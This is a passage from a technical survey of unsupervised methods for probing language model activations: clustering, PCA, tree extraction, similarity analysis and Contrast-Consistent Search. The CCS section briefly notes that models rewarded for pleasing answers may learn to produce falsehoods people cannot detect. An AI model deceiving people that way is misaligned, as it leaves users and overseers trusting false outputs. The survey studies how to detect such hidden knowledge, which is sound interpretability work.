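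Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1 per cent) to be meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters could merge with their nearest neighbour in the tree to form a larger meaningful group. Many of the distinctions were finer than those in any standard tag set. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages and its neighbour held those used for sums of money, whereas a part-of-speech tagger labels both as cardinal numbers. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals. One grouped words for female relatives with "maid", "nanny" and "housekeeper", although the sentences did not specify anyone's sex.

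Dalvi and colleagues also checked whether each of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer matched a known category, counting a match if at least 90 per cent of the cluster's words had the same label.

| Category | Matching clusters (%) |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30 |
| Upper or lower case | 23 |
| Semantic tags | 10 |
| Grammatical supertags | 8.7 |
| Phrase type | 6.3 |
| WordNet (a dictionary of word meanings) | 3.9 |
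| First word of the sentence | 3.5 |

Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes raised their share to 50 per cent. For part of speech and several other categories, Dalvi and colleagues took the labels from classifiers they had built on BERT itself and trained on annotated text. Where such a classifier's errors follow BERT's own groupings, the match will look better than it should.

Some unmatched clusters combine known categories, such as several verb forms, while others fit no existing category but still make sense, such as a cluster of compound words. The rest looked arbitrary to the annotators. The main attraction of the method is discovering groups like the compound words, but this depends on people naming clusters by inspection. People are good at finding something in common among twenty words, especially when they can give a cluster any number of labels and invent new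 ones. The three annotators agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their judgements are not arbitrary. But agreement can't show how much of the structure came from training. To test that, annotators would need to judge clusters from both trained and untrained networks without knowing which were which.

In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) learned 2,000 "states", each a vector of 768 numbers, rather than clustering words one by one. The dot product r · s measures how well a word's activation r fits a state s, and the dot product of two states' vectors measures how strongly one tends to follow the other. A small decoder reconstructs the sentence from its sequence of states, which trains the states to summarise both words and how they combine, without labels. The paper also includes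 a random baseline, which changes how its results look.

Using the same 90 per cent threshold, Fu and Lapata found that 804 states from BERT's last layer matched a part of speech, while 1,069 matched none of the five kinds of annotation they tried. For the baseline, they drew the state vectors at random, with the mean and variance of BERT's last-layer activations, and left them fixed. Of these random states, 392 matched a part of speech and 1,159 matched none of the annotations. BERT therefore had about twice as many part-of-speech states as the baseline, but only slightly fewer unmatched ones. Part-of-speech states also covered almost the same share of word occurrences in both cases, 53.2 per cent for BERT and 53.0 per cent for the random vectors. They attribute the baseline's success to the decoder, which can learn to reconstruct sentences even from random states.

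Annotators also rated 144 of the unmatched last-layer states and could not interpret 22 of them. Of the rest, 56 grouped words by meaning, 40 by grammar or word form and 26 by similar spelling. Fu and Lapata report no such ratings for the random states, so these figures have the same weakness as the 87.1 per cent.

The comparison between layers is more informative, because it shows that context has evidently changed which words count as similar. In BERT's embedding layer, the dollar sign shares a state with "size", "type" and "numbers", but in the last layer it shares one with "money", "cost" and "pay". Words such as "to" and "and" fall into a few very large states at the bottom of the network and are spread across the whole range of states at the top.

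### How many clusters, and of what

Neither group found a principled way to choose the number of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods, the elbow (finding the point after which adding clusters barely reduces the k-means sum) and the silhouette (comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest). They found both unreliable and chose 1,000 clusters because this avoided very large clusters without producing many that had fewer than five distinct words. Fu and Lapata chose 2,000 states because using 100 grouped together words with different roles, and using 10,000 separated words with the same role. Both choices are sensible, but they rely on the researchers' idea of a good cluster, and they affect the share of clusters that match a category. Naming very many clusters also makes memorisation possible again.

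Some newer methods replace the fixed number with thresholds, but the problem remains. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, run each vocabulary item through a model on its own and keep only the sign of each number in the activation. They collect the items whose signs best match those of a given starting item, and divide these into groups using the dimensions on which they disagree. A group counts as a concept if its members share more signs than a random group of the same size would. Groups from different starting items are merged if they share at least 90 per cent of their combined members. The resulting catalogues contain between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts, depending on the model and on where they read the signs. One catalogue for Mistral 7B has 81,006 concepts, although the model's vocabulary has only about 32,000 items.

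The concepts separate their own members from random vocabulary items almost perfectly, but this result is close to guaranteed because Nalagatla and colleagues selected the members for sharing those signs. Their test on 175 familiar concepts, such as animals and emotions, is more independent, but it starts from 50 hand-picked words per concept, so it is supervised in the sense used here.

A common word with thousands of similar activations can fill a cluster by itself, and the cluster then reveals only the word's identity. Dalvi and colleagues prevented this by discarding every word that occurred more than ten times. They also discarded words that occurred once and closed-class words such as prepositions and pronouns. Their clusters must therefore contain at least 21 distinct words on average, but the sample excludes many of the words that mark grammatical structure in English. This may partly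 explain why 152 of the annotators' 174 labels concern meaning and only one concerns syntax.

The one syntactic label is for words that begin a sentence. Clusters matching this label appear only in BERT's last layers, not in the embedding layer, even though that layer explicitly encodes position. A cluster of first names may therefore have formed partly because of where the names appeared in their sentences. An annotator who sees only the names can easily miss this, so Dalvi and colleagues let a cluster have several labels.

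### Labels that enter by another route

Some methods lie between supervised and unsupervised probing. Michael and colleagues wanted to direct clustering towards grammar without giving away the answer, so they trained a probe on a yes-or-no question and looked at how it divided up the cases where the answer was yes. For example, the probe learns whether a phrase is a named entity, and nobody tells it that some entities are people and others are dates. With an input x and N hidden classes, each with its own weights Wᵢ, the probability of "yes" is

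P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One hidden class with a high score is enough for a "yes", so different classes can specialise in different kinds of entity. Left alone, the probe tends to use very few classes. Michael and colleagues therefore added one penalty for leaving classes unused and another for dividing a single input among several classes. They allowed 32 classes.

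They scored the result with B-cubed. For each item, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same true label, and recall is the share of that label's items that fall in its cluster. On entities, the combined score (F1) was 0.50 for both ELMo and BERT, compared with 0.26 for BERT's context-free embeddings. In a preliminary run on BERT, an ordinary probe trained on the entity types scored 0.87. Scores for the hidden classes varied widely by type. ELMo's reached 0.81 on people and BERT's 0.70 on dates, but neither exceeded 0.03 on laws, languages or events. Both networks also grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with ordinals like "third" and kept them apart from larger numbers, a distinction absent from the annotation.

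The yes-or-no labels don't include types, so the probe could not have memorised that a phrase is a date. But the labels did influence which features the probe kept, and the researchers chose the penalty strengths by comparing results with the true types. Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity and low power, so recovering "person" is strong evidence that the distinction is prominent in the activations, but missing "law" is little evidence that the distinction isn't prominent.

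DirectProbe, which Zhou and Srikumar introduced in 2021, uses labels more openly. Instead of training a classifier, it starts with each labelled activation as its own cluster and merges nearby clusters with the same label, as long as the region spanned by the merged cluster doesn't overlap one with a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. If it ends with many, the labels are intermixed. This describes the geometry without depending on how well a classifier trained. But the labels determine every merge, so DirectProbe is a supervised method with few or no trained parameters, and a good result can be uninformative. In 768 dimensions, any 769 points in general position will form one cluster per label even if the labels are random. The number of clusters is informative only when there are many more examples than dimensions.

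LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, take their labels from the model itself. They put the same question before every input, for instance whether an object can be found in the desert, and record how the activation changes:

Δ(p) = m(Q‖p) − m(p)

Here m is the activation at the last token of the final layer, p is the input and Q‖p is the input with the question in front. The average of Δ over all inputs is a direction found without labels. Sorting the inputs by the model's own answers and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction that separates "yes" from "no". This is unsupervised only in the sense that no human annotates the inputs. The question specifies which property to look for, and the model's answers act as labels.

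They also train classifiers to predict those answers, and compare activations with and without the question. They score each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" input above a random "no" input, so guessing would score 0.50. For desert objects, adding the question raised the score from 0.91 to 0.94 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For recognising malicious prompts from an unfamiliar data set, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Some improvement was likely, because the model computes its answer from the same activation that the classifier reads. The low score on malicious prompts is more surprising, and suggests that the classifier learned patterns specific to the data sets it trained on.

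LeVi and colleagues report their most striking figure for a different task, choosing which of six data sets would most improve a detector of malicious prompts. Using the best combination of three similarity scores gave the correct choice in 18 of 19 trials (94.7 per cent). The other 31 trials lacked the data that this combination needed. LeVi and colleagues also selected the combination using the same trials on which they report its accuracy, and the scores they tried allow 41,664 combinations of three. The best pair of scores that worked on all 50 trials gave the correct choice in 62.0 per cent of them, well above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing, but they selected this pair in the same way.

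### Principal components of a model's own answers

PCA usually describes how activations vary across a body of text, so its results depend on the text chosen. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) instead apply it to activations from a model's answers to a single prompt. They sample 30 answers with enough randomness to make them differ, then average the activations of each answer's tokens at the second-to-last layer. They keep the top two principal components, which should reflect how the answers vary, since the prompt is the same every time.

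A second language model, Llama-3-8B, named each component. It read two texts, generated while the activations were pushed towards opposite ends of the component, and gave a single word for the difference in style, such as "formality". Separately, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, making 245 different requests in all. A component counted as correct if a text-similarity model rated its name close enough to a request.

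On the strongest model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 per cent of the components matched a request. They recovered 43.6 per cent of what each person had asked for, out of a possible maximum of about 51.7 per cent, since two components can't cover a list of four requests. People shown the pairs of generated texts gave the names one of the top two marks for accuracy in 75.6 per cent of ratings. Repeating the sampling with nine random seeds produced the same named styles 82.5 per cent of the time.

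Mallavarapu and Gu also ran PCA on vectors that a separate text-similarity model produced from the answers' text. Only 38.4 per cent of those components matched a request, and many tracked length or shared vocabulary. This is good evidence that the activations of the model that wrote the answers organise style more clearly than a general-purpose summary of the text does. It is weaker evidence about the 72.8 per cent itself, because a broad name like "formality" could match requests for almost any prompt. Comparing each component with requests made for a different prompt would show how often that happens. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or formatting in the activations either, so a component named for a style may partly measure the number of bullet points.

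The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an early DeepSeek model, where only 35.3 per cent of components matched. Its top components mostly reflected the structure and format of the answers. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model's training tied style and format together. They also raise the possibility that the model represents styles separately, but that these vary less than the formatting and so fall below the top two components. They did not examine the lower components, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

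## Trees and similarity structure read without a trained classifier

Clusters sort words into groups, but much of grammar concerns how words relate to each other. In "Birds often eat seeds", "birds" is the subject of "eat" and "often" modifies it. Linguists draw these relations as a dependency tree, which links every word except one, the root, to its grammatical parent, or head. Several methods try to read such trees, or tables of similarities between items, from a network without training a classifier. These methods have few or no parameters that could memorise labels, but much of a tree's structure can come from the algorithm that builds it rather than from the network.

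### The structural probe, a supervised contrast

The best-known way of reading trees from activations uses labels. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether distances between activations could match distances in the sentence's syntax tree, measured as the number of links on the path between two words. The accompanying article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "was" is one link from "chef" but four links from "store", the word right before it.

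The probe is a matrix B that multiplies the activations before anyone measures the distance:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these values as close as possible to the distances in hand-annotated trees. For a new sentence, the researcher computes d for every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones. Squared distances can also represent a tree exactly. If every link is a step of length one at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

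The table gives the share of links recovered, ignoring their direction, and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no network | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Untrained layer on top of those embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
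| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Linking neighbouring words recovers almost half of the tree, and the untrained layer mostly makes small departures from that chain. Training ELMo's first layer adds about 17 points. A probe matrix with 64 or 128 rows does as well as a full one, so syntax seems to take up a small part of the representation space. But even with 64 rows, the probe for BERT-large has 65,536 weights, all fitted to annotated trees.

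Those weights partly capture meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense sentences with normal grammar. On the nonsense sentences, one probe recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average, and in one comparison BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53 per cent. The probes still beat the baselines in most cases, so they find some syntax, but they also rely on which words usually occur together.

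Researchers still use the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the same protocol with 64 rows, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) confirms that scores on BERT level off around the middle layers. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues scored each grammatical relation separately on five models, the largest of them GPT-J-6B. The probe recovers fixed constructions such as passive auxiliaries best and links between whole clauses worst. Recovery drops steeply over the first few words of separation, then levels off. It also drops when the heads of a relation differ greatly from one another. A single overall score therefore does not show how much of it comes from short, predictable links.

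### Perturbed masking

BERT learned its weights largely by guessing words hidden behind a mask. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used this to measure how much one word affects another without training a probe:

1. They mask word i, run BERT, and record the vector at position i.
2. They mask word j as well, run BERT again, and record the new vector at position i.
3. They take the distance between the two vectors as the impact of word j on word i.
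4. They repeat this for every pair and fill a matrix with the impacts.
5. They pass the matrix to a parsing algorithm, which returns a tree.

Word i must be masked throughout because its vector would otherwise mostly reflect the word itself. A four-word sentence takes ten runs, four with one word masked and six with two. The impact can differ by direction, since "eat" may help BERT predict "seeds" more than the reverse.

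The invented matrix below shows how the last step works. Each row is the word BERT has to guess, and each column is the second word masked.

| | Birds | often | eat | seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Birds** | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **often** | 1 | – | 4 | 1 |
| **eat** | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |
| **seeds** | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |

The algorithm treats a large impact as a sign that the column word is the head of the row word. If "eat" is the root, each of the other three words needs one head. All three have their highest value in the "eat" column, so attaching them to "eat" gives the highest possible total, 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. This is also the tree a linguist would draw. In longer sentences the highest values may form a loop, and the algorithm then searches for the highest-scoring tree without one.

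Two details matter for interpreting the scores. First, Wu and colleagues took the root from the annotation for both BERT and the baselines, which slightly raises all the results. When they later did without the annotated root, they chose the word with the largest row total, which in the example is also "eat". Second, linking every word to its neighbour, without any network, already recovers two of the three links in the example.

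Their main scores are the percentage of words attached to the correct head. The short sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the others from a standard multilingual collection.

| Method | Short sentences | Full-length sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Eisner's algorithm | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Next word is the head | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Previous word is the head | 20.6 | 10.7 |
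| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The choice of algorithm changes the score by seven to eight points. Eisner's algorithm allows only trees whose links do not cross, which suits English, while Chu-Liu/Edmonds allows any tree. On short sentences, BERT scores about 42 points above its untrained version but only nine above a baseline that always picks the next word as the head. On the full-length sentences, its lead over that baseline is under seven points, and with Chu-Liu/Edmonds BERT scores below the baseline.

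The untrained-model baseline is too weak, because a trained network could beat it just by being more sensitive to nearby words. Wu and colleagues concede that most of the relations they recover are simple and local. Ignoring link direction widens BERT's lead over the rule to about 12 points on the full-length sentences, so BERT does seem to reflect some links that the rule misses.

They also applied the method to whole documents, masking a span of text instead of a word. BERT's trees scored about 34 per cent, far above the 6.3 per cent from random weights but below the 41.5 per cent from attaching every span to the previous one.

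### How much the tree algorithm supplies

The problem is clearer for phrase trees, which divide a sentence into nested groups of words. Wu and colleagues build these from the top down, splitting each stretch of words where impacts are high within the resulting parts and low between them. Their simplest baseline is a right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the second, and so on. This baseline is strong because English tends to put long phrases last.

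Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, ran the same splitting algorithm first on random vectors instead of BERT's, and then on distances computed from the annotated tree. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method finds.

| Input | F1, short sentences | F1, standard test set |
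|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Distances from the annotated tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |
| None (right-branching tree) | 56.7 | 39.8 |

Most of the 58.0 score on short sentences can therefore be reached without BERT, partly because short sentences have few possible trees and partly because the algorithm favours right-branching ones. BERT's trees also agree better with right-branching trees (78.6) than with the annotation (58.0). On the standard test set, Wu and colleagues found that removing the algorithm's right-branching preference lowered the score by only 0.9 points, but BERT's whole lead over the right-branching baseline there is 2.3 points.

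The same table also supports a more favourable reading than Niu and colleagues give. Even distances taken from the correct tree only reach 50.1 on the standard test set, so the algorithm loses a lot of the information in its input. BERT closes about 60 per cent of the gap between random vectors and that score. The correct-tree result makes it hard to treat 42.1 as a measure of how much syntax BERT encodes, although it is not a strict ceiling, because the algorithm was designed for impacts rather than distances.

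Trees read from BERT contain more of the noun phrases than right-branching trees do (44.6 per cent against 25.0) and more of the prepositional phrases (50.6 against 42.4), but far fewer of the verb phrases (47.0 against 71.8). Wu and colleagues emphasise that the BERT trees contain 51.9 per cent of subordinate clauses, over three times as many as an earlier network built for unsupervised parsing found, but right-branching trees contain 68.8 per cent.

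### Whose tree is the right one

A low score can also mean that the network organises sentences differently from the annotators. In "It closed on Sunday", Wu and colleagues' method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the head in their reference annotation is "Sunday". An older annotation scheme also makes "on" the head. This explanation for a low score is legitimate, but it could be given for almost any error, so it needs a separate test.

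Wu and colleagues tested the trees by giving them to a classifier that judges opinions about particular features of laptops and restaurants. On laptops, the classifier was 76.0 per cent accurate with BERT's trees, 76.1 with trees from a trained parser and 74.4 with simple chains. On restaurants, the figures were 81.2, 81.0 and 80.8. The trees may be useful, but chains came within two points of the parser's trees on both, so the task can't show much about whether a tree is correct.

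The choice of annotation affects the structural probe as well. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) compares Universal Dependencies with a variant closer to surface structure. Universal Dependencies links content words directly and would choose "Sunday", while the variant would choose "on". In most languages, the structural probe matched Universal Dependencies better on both BERT and ELMo. Perturbed masking chose "on" in the one example above, so the two methods may recover different trees from BERT, and neither result shows which tree, if any, BERT computes.

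Unlike the other methods described so far, perturbed masking is an intervention, but it changes only the input. A large impact shows that BERT's vector for one word is sensitive to another word, which can happen for many reasons. For example, hiding "York" would greatly affect a guess at "New" because the two words often occur together, whatever their grammatical relation. The tree itself comes from a parsing algorithm that processes the impact matrix outside the network. Testing whether BERT uses an internal tree would require changing its internal activations.

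### Attention weights and raw distances

Other methods take the matrix directly from the network. In each layer of a model like BERT, several attention heads pass information between words. For every word, a head computes a weight for each word in the sentence. These weights add up to one and determine how much each word contributes to the next vector of the word being updated. A researcher can treat the weights as scores for possible links and run Chu-Liu/Edmonds on them.

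Reading syntax from attention weights needs no training or extra model runs, but the results are limited. Wu and colleagues report that a 2019 reassessment of such studies found no attention head that could parse whole sentences. Some attention heads do follow particular grammatical relations, and Vigneaux and colleagues note that in most of those identified in BERT, the dependent word attends mainly to its syntactic head. However, finding these attention heads requires labels. BERT-base has 144 of them, so choosing the best one for a relation adds at most about seven bits of label information, and choosing separately for 40 relations adds at most about 290. Attention weights also do not show how much a head's contribution affects the output, which has led to a long dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour.

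Researchers can also build a tree from the plain distances between activations, without the matrix B. As with k-means, these distances reflect much besides syntax. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that this is why the structural probe first uses labels to find the part of the space where distance matches the tree. Without labels, the researcher has to assume that syntax already dominates the distances.

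The transition scores between the states that Fu and Lapata learned from BERT also capture relations between words. States for function words such as "to" and "and" connect to many states for content words. But the scores cover only neighbouring words.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008 for neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models that had no units in common. The method compares distances between items instead of the activation vectors themselves. The researcher chooses n items, such as words or sentences, and builds a matrix of how dissimilar each pair's activations are. A second matrix gives the dissimilarity of the same pairs from another source, such as another network, human judgements or a set of parse trees. The researcher then correlates the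 two matrices over the n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, often with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

The method requires no fitting, and the two sides it compares can have different numbers of dimensions. According to Belinkov, researchers have used it both for single relations, such as which word is a verb's subject, and for whole syntactic trees.

Niu and colleagues compared BERT's impact matrix with annotated phrase trees in this way, but only for adjacent words. If words in the same small phrase affect each other most, impact should fall as distance in the tree grows, giving a strong negative correlation. The average correlations per sentence were instead weakly positive, between 0.15 and 0.30. This counts against the assumption behind the splitting algorithm, at least for adjacent words.

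Even a sizeable correlation may have little to do with the structure in the reference matrix. In "Birds often eat seeds", the tree distance is one for each pair that includes "eat" and two for the others, while distances in word order range from one to three. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.45, so activations that encoded only word position would appear to encode some syntax. In Hewitt and Manning's data, distances along the chain of neighbouring words had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true tree distances. A similarity study of syntax therefore needs a second reference matrix for word order, and preferably others for word identity and meaning, to show that the tree explains something they don't.

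A few dimensions with large values can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose a network encodes the tree for the four words perfectly, with "eat" at zero and each other word one unit away along its own axis. The squared distances then equal the tree distances, and the correlation is 1. Now add a dimension with the value 10 for the first word of a sentence and 0 for the rest. Every squared distance from "Birds" grows by 100, and the correlation falls to 0.34 and the rank correlation to 0.70, although the network's encoding of the tree is unchanged. A minimum spanning tree would still recover all three links, because "eat" remains the nearest word to "Birds". The structural probe would learn to give the extra dimension no weight. Similarity analysis uses no labels that could show the dimension is irrelevant, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether to rescale or remove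 such dimensions.

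## Searching for truth by logical consistency

Clusters, principal components and trees capture whatever structure dominates a set of activations, and researchers interpret it afterwards. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) instead looks for a property chosen in advance, whether a model represents a statement as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted the probe without labels, using the logical rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Many features other than truth also fit this rule, and much of the later research examines which feature a CCS probe finds.

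### Why labels for truth are a problem

Human labels for nouns and verbs are mostly reliable, but labels for truth are less so because people often share the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that one rewarded for answers people like may learn to produce falsehoods people can't detect. Similarly, if annotators share a misconception, the supervised probe that best fits their labels may detect what people tend to believe rather than what the model represents as true. More data does not help if the new labels contain the same mistake.

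*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty. Labels record what people know, or think they know, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows.

Researchers still need labels to evaluate CCS. Burns and colleagues used standard data sets, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative, so their results show how well CCS recovers answers that people already have. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up. The claim that CCS would also work where human labels are wrong is an extrapolation.

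### Building the probe

CCS starts with a list of yes-or-no questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once with each answer, to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For film reviews, the two endings may be "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activation φ at the last token of each.

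The two activations differ in their final word as well as in truth, and a probe could easily pick up the final word. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of each group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of all the x⁺ texts and μ⁻ is the mean activation of all the x⁻ texts. Subtracting these means removes the effect of the final word but keeps the difference between true and false texts, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were right for every question, the subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced the two answers in each data set, which requires labels.

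The probe is linear, and σ again keeps its output between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Training adjusts the direction θ and the constant b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, a total of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give losses of 0 and 0.25. Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest total loss, which required no labels.

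To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. With 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this check depends only on the sign of

θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻))

CCS therefore classifies a pair by the difference between its two activations, and true and false statements need not lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one data set, they compared probes on the two halves of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but the probe was only 52.3 per cent accurate, compared with 97.8 per cent for the decoder probe.

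The losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy on each test set, which adds one bit of label information. This barely inflates the scores. A probe that guesses at random on 400 questions would score about 52 per cent on average instead of 50.

One way to fix the sign without labels is to join two statements from different groups with "and". One of the two must be false, so the joined statement is false, and whichever group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate joined statements.

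### Accuracy, and how much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten data sets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and other tasks. The averages below exclude T0 because its training included nine of the ten data sets. "Calibrated" means they shifted the threshold between a model's two answers until the model gave each answer half the time.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
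|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of pair differences | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Supervised logistic regression | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS's four-point lead over the calibrated answers comes mostly from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 per cent. The average gain on the other four models was under two points, and CCS did slightly worse on RoBERTa.

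Other tests give better evidence that CCS can find something the model's output does not reveal. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its encoder rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. But the absurd answers had little effect on most of the models, and a prefix of correct answers caused a similar drop, so the drop may not show that the model was imitating falsehoods. The accuracy of CCS on the decoder also fell, from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

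Another test used prompts arranged so that the output of DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, should carry little information about the answer. CCS identified the sentiment of Amazon product reviews with 93.7 per cent accuracy, while a method based on the output reached 71.6 per cent. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the data sets, about the same as probes trained and tested on the same data set.

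The principal-component result in the table is harder to reconcile with the theory behind CCS. The principal-component method takes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each pair, finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and splits the pairs at zero. It does not use consistency, yet its accuracy is within about a point of that of CCS. In Fry and colleagues' experiments on five data sets, it was more accurate than CCS, at 73.1 per cent against 71.1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

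Fry and colleagues got 63.9 per cent from directions chosen at random, with no fitting. Random directions account for about two-thirds of CCS's lead over guessing, although choosing the better sign for each direction probably raised their score. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs. A pair contains no label, but it gives the method a lot of guidance by specifying that two nearly identical texts differ in truth.

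### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, as far as the losses are concerned, any yes-or-no feature of the question will do. Let h(q) be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0, for example whether question q has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with

p(x⁺) = h(q)

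p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]², which is zero. The confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also zero because one of the two values is always 0. The probe's average prediction is h(q), and its total CCS loss is the lowest possible, even if the probe counts letters.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem starts from any existing probe. For every question on which its answer differs from the feature the researcher wants to imitate, replace both probabilities with one minus their value. A pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this asymmetry and correct it by using

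min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, the altered probe has exactly the same loss as the original but reproduces the chosen feature on every question.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. For example, a network probably has no direction for whether a question has an even number of letters, so a linear probe could not detect it. Linearity restricts the probe less when there is little training data. With 4,000 dimensions and activations in general position, a linear probe can reproduce any split of about 2,000 training pairs with almost no loss, as long as both answers occur. But a probe fitted to an arbitrary split would fail on new questions, so a feature that generalises must be one the network encodes.

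Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentanglement. The prompt, the model and the training procedure may determine which of the many solutions a CCS probe reaches.

### Distracting words and opinions

To see which features CCS picks in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran it on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. They ran each method from 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

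The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the added words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed", and a substantial number of CCS runs did so with 100 per cent accuracy. Supervised logistic regression could still identify sentiment, so the activations still encoded it, but the added words had become more prominent.

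Few real data sets contain anything as odd as this, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction, a character called Alice who expressed a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the "positive" or "negative" that Alice used earlier, rather than track an opinion.

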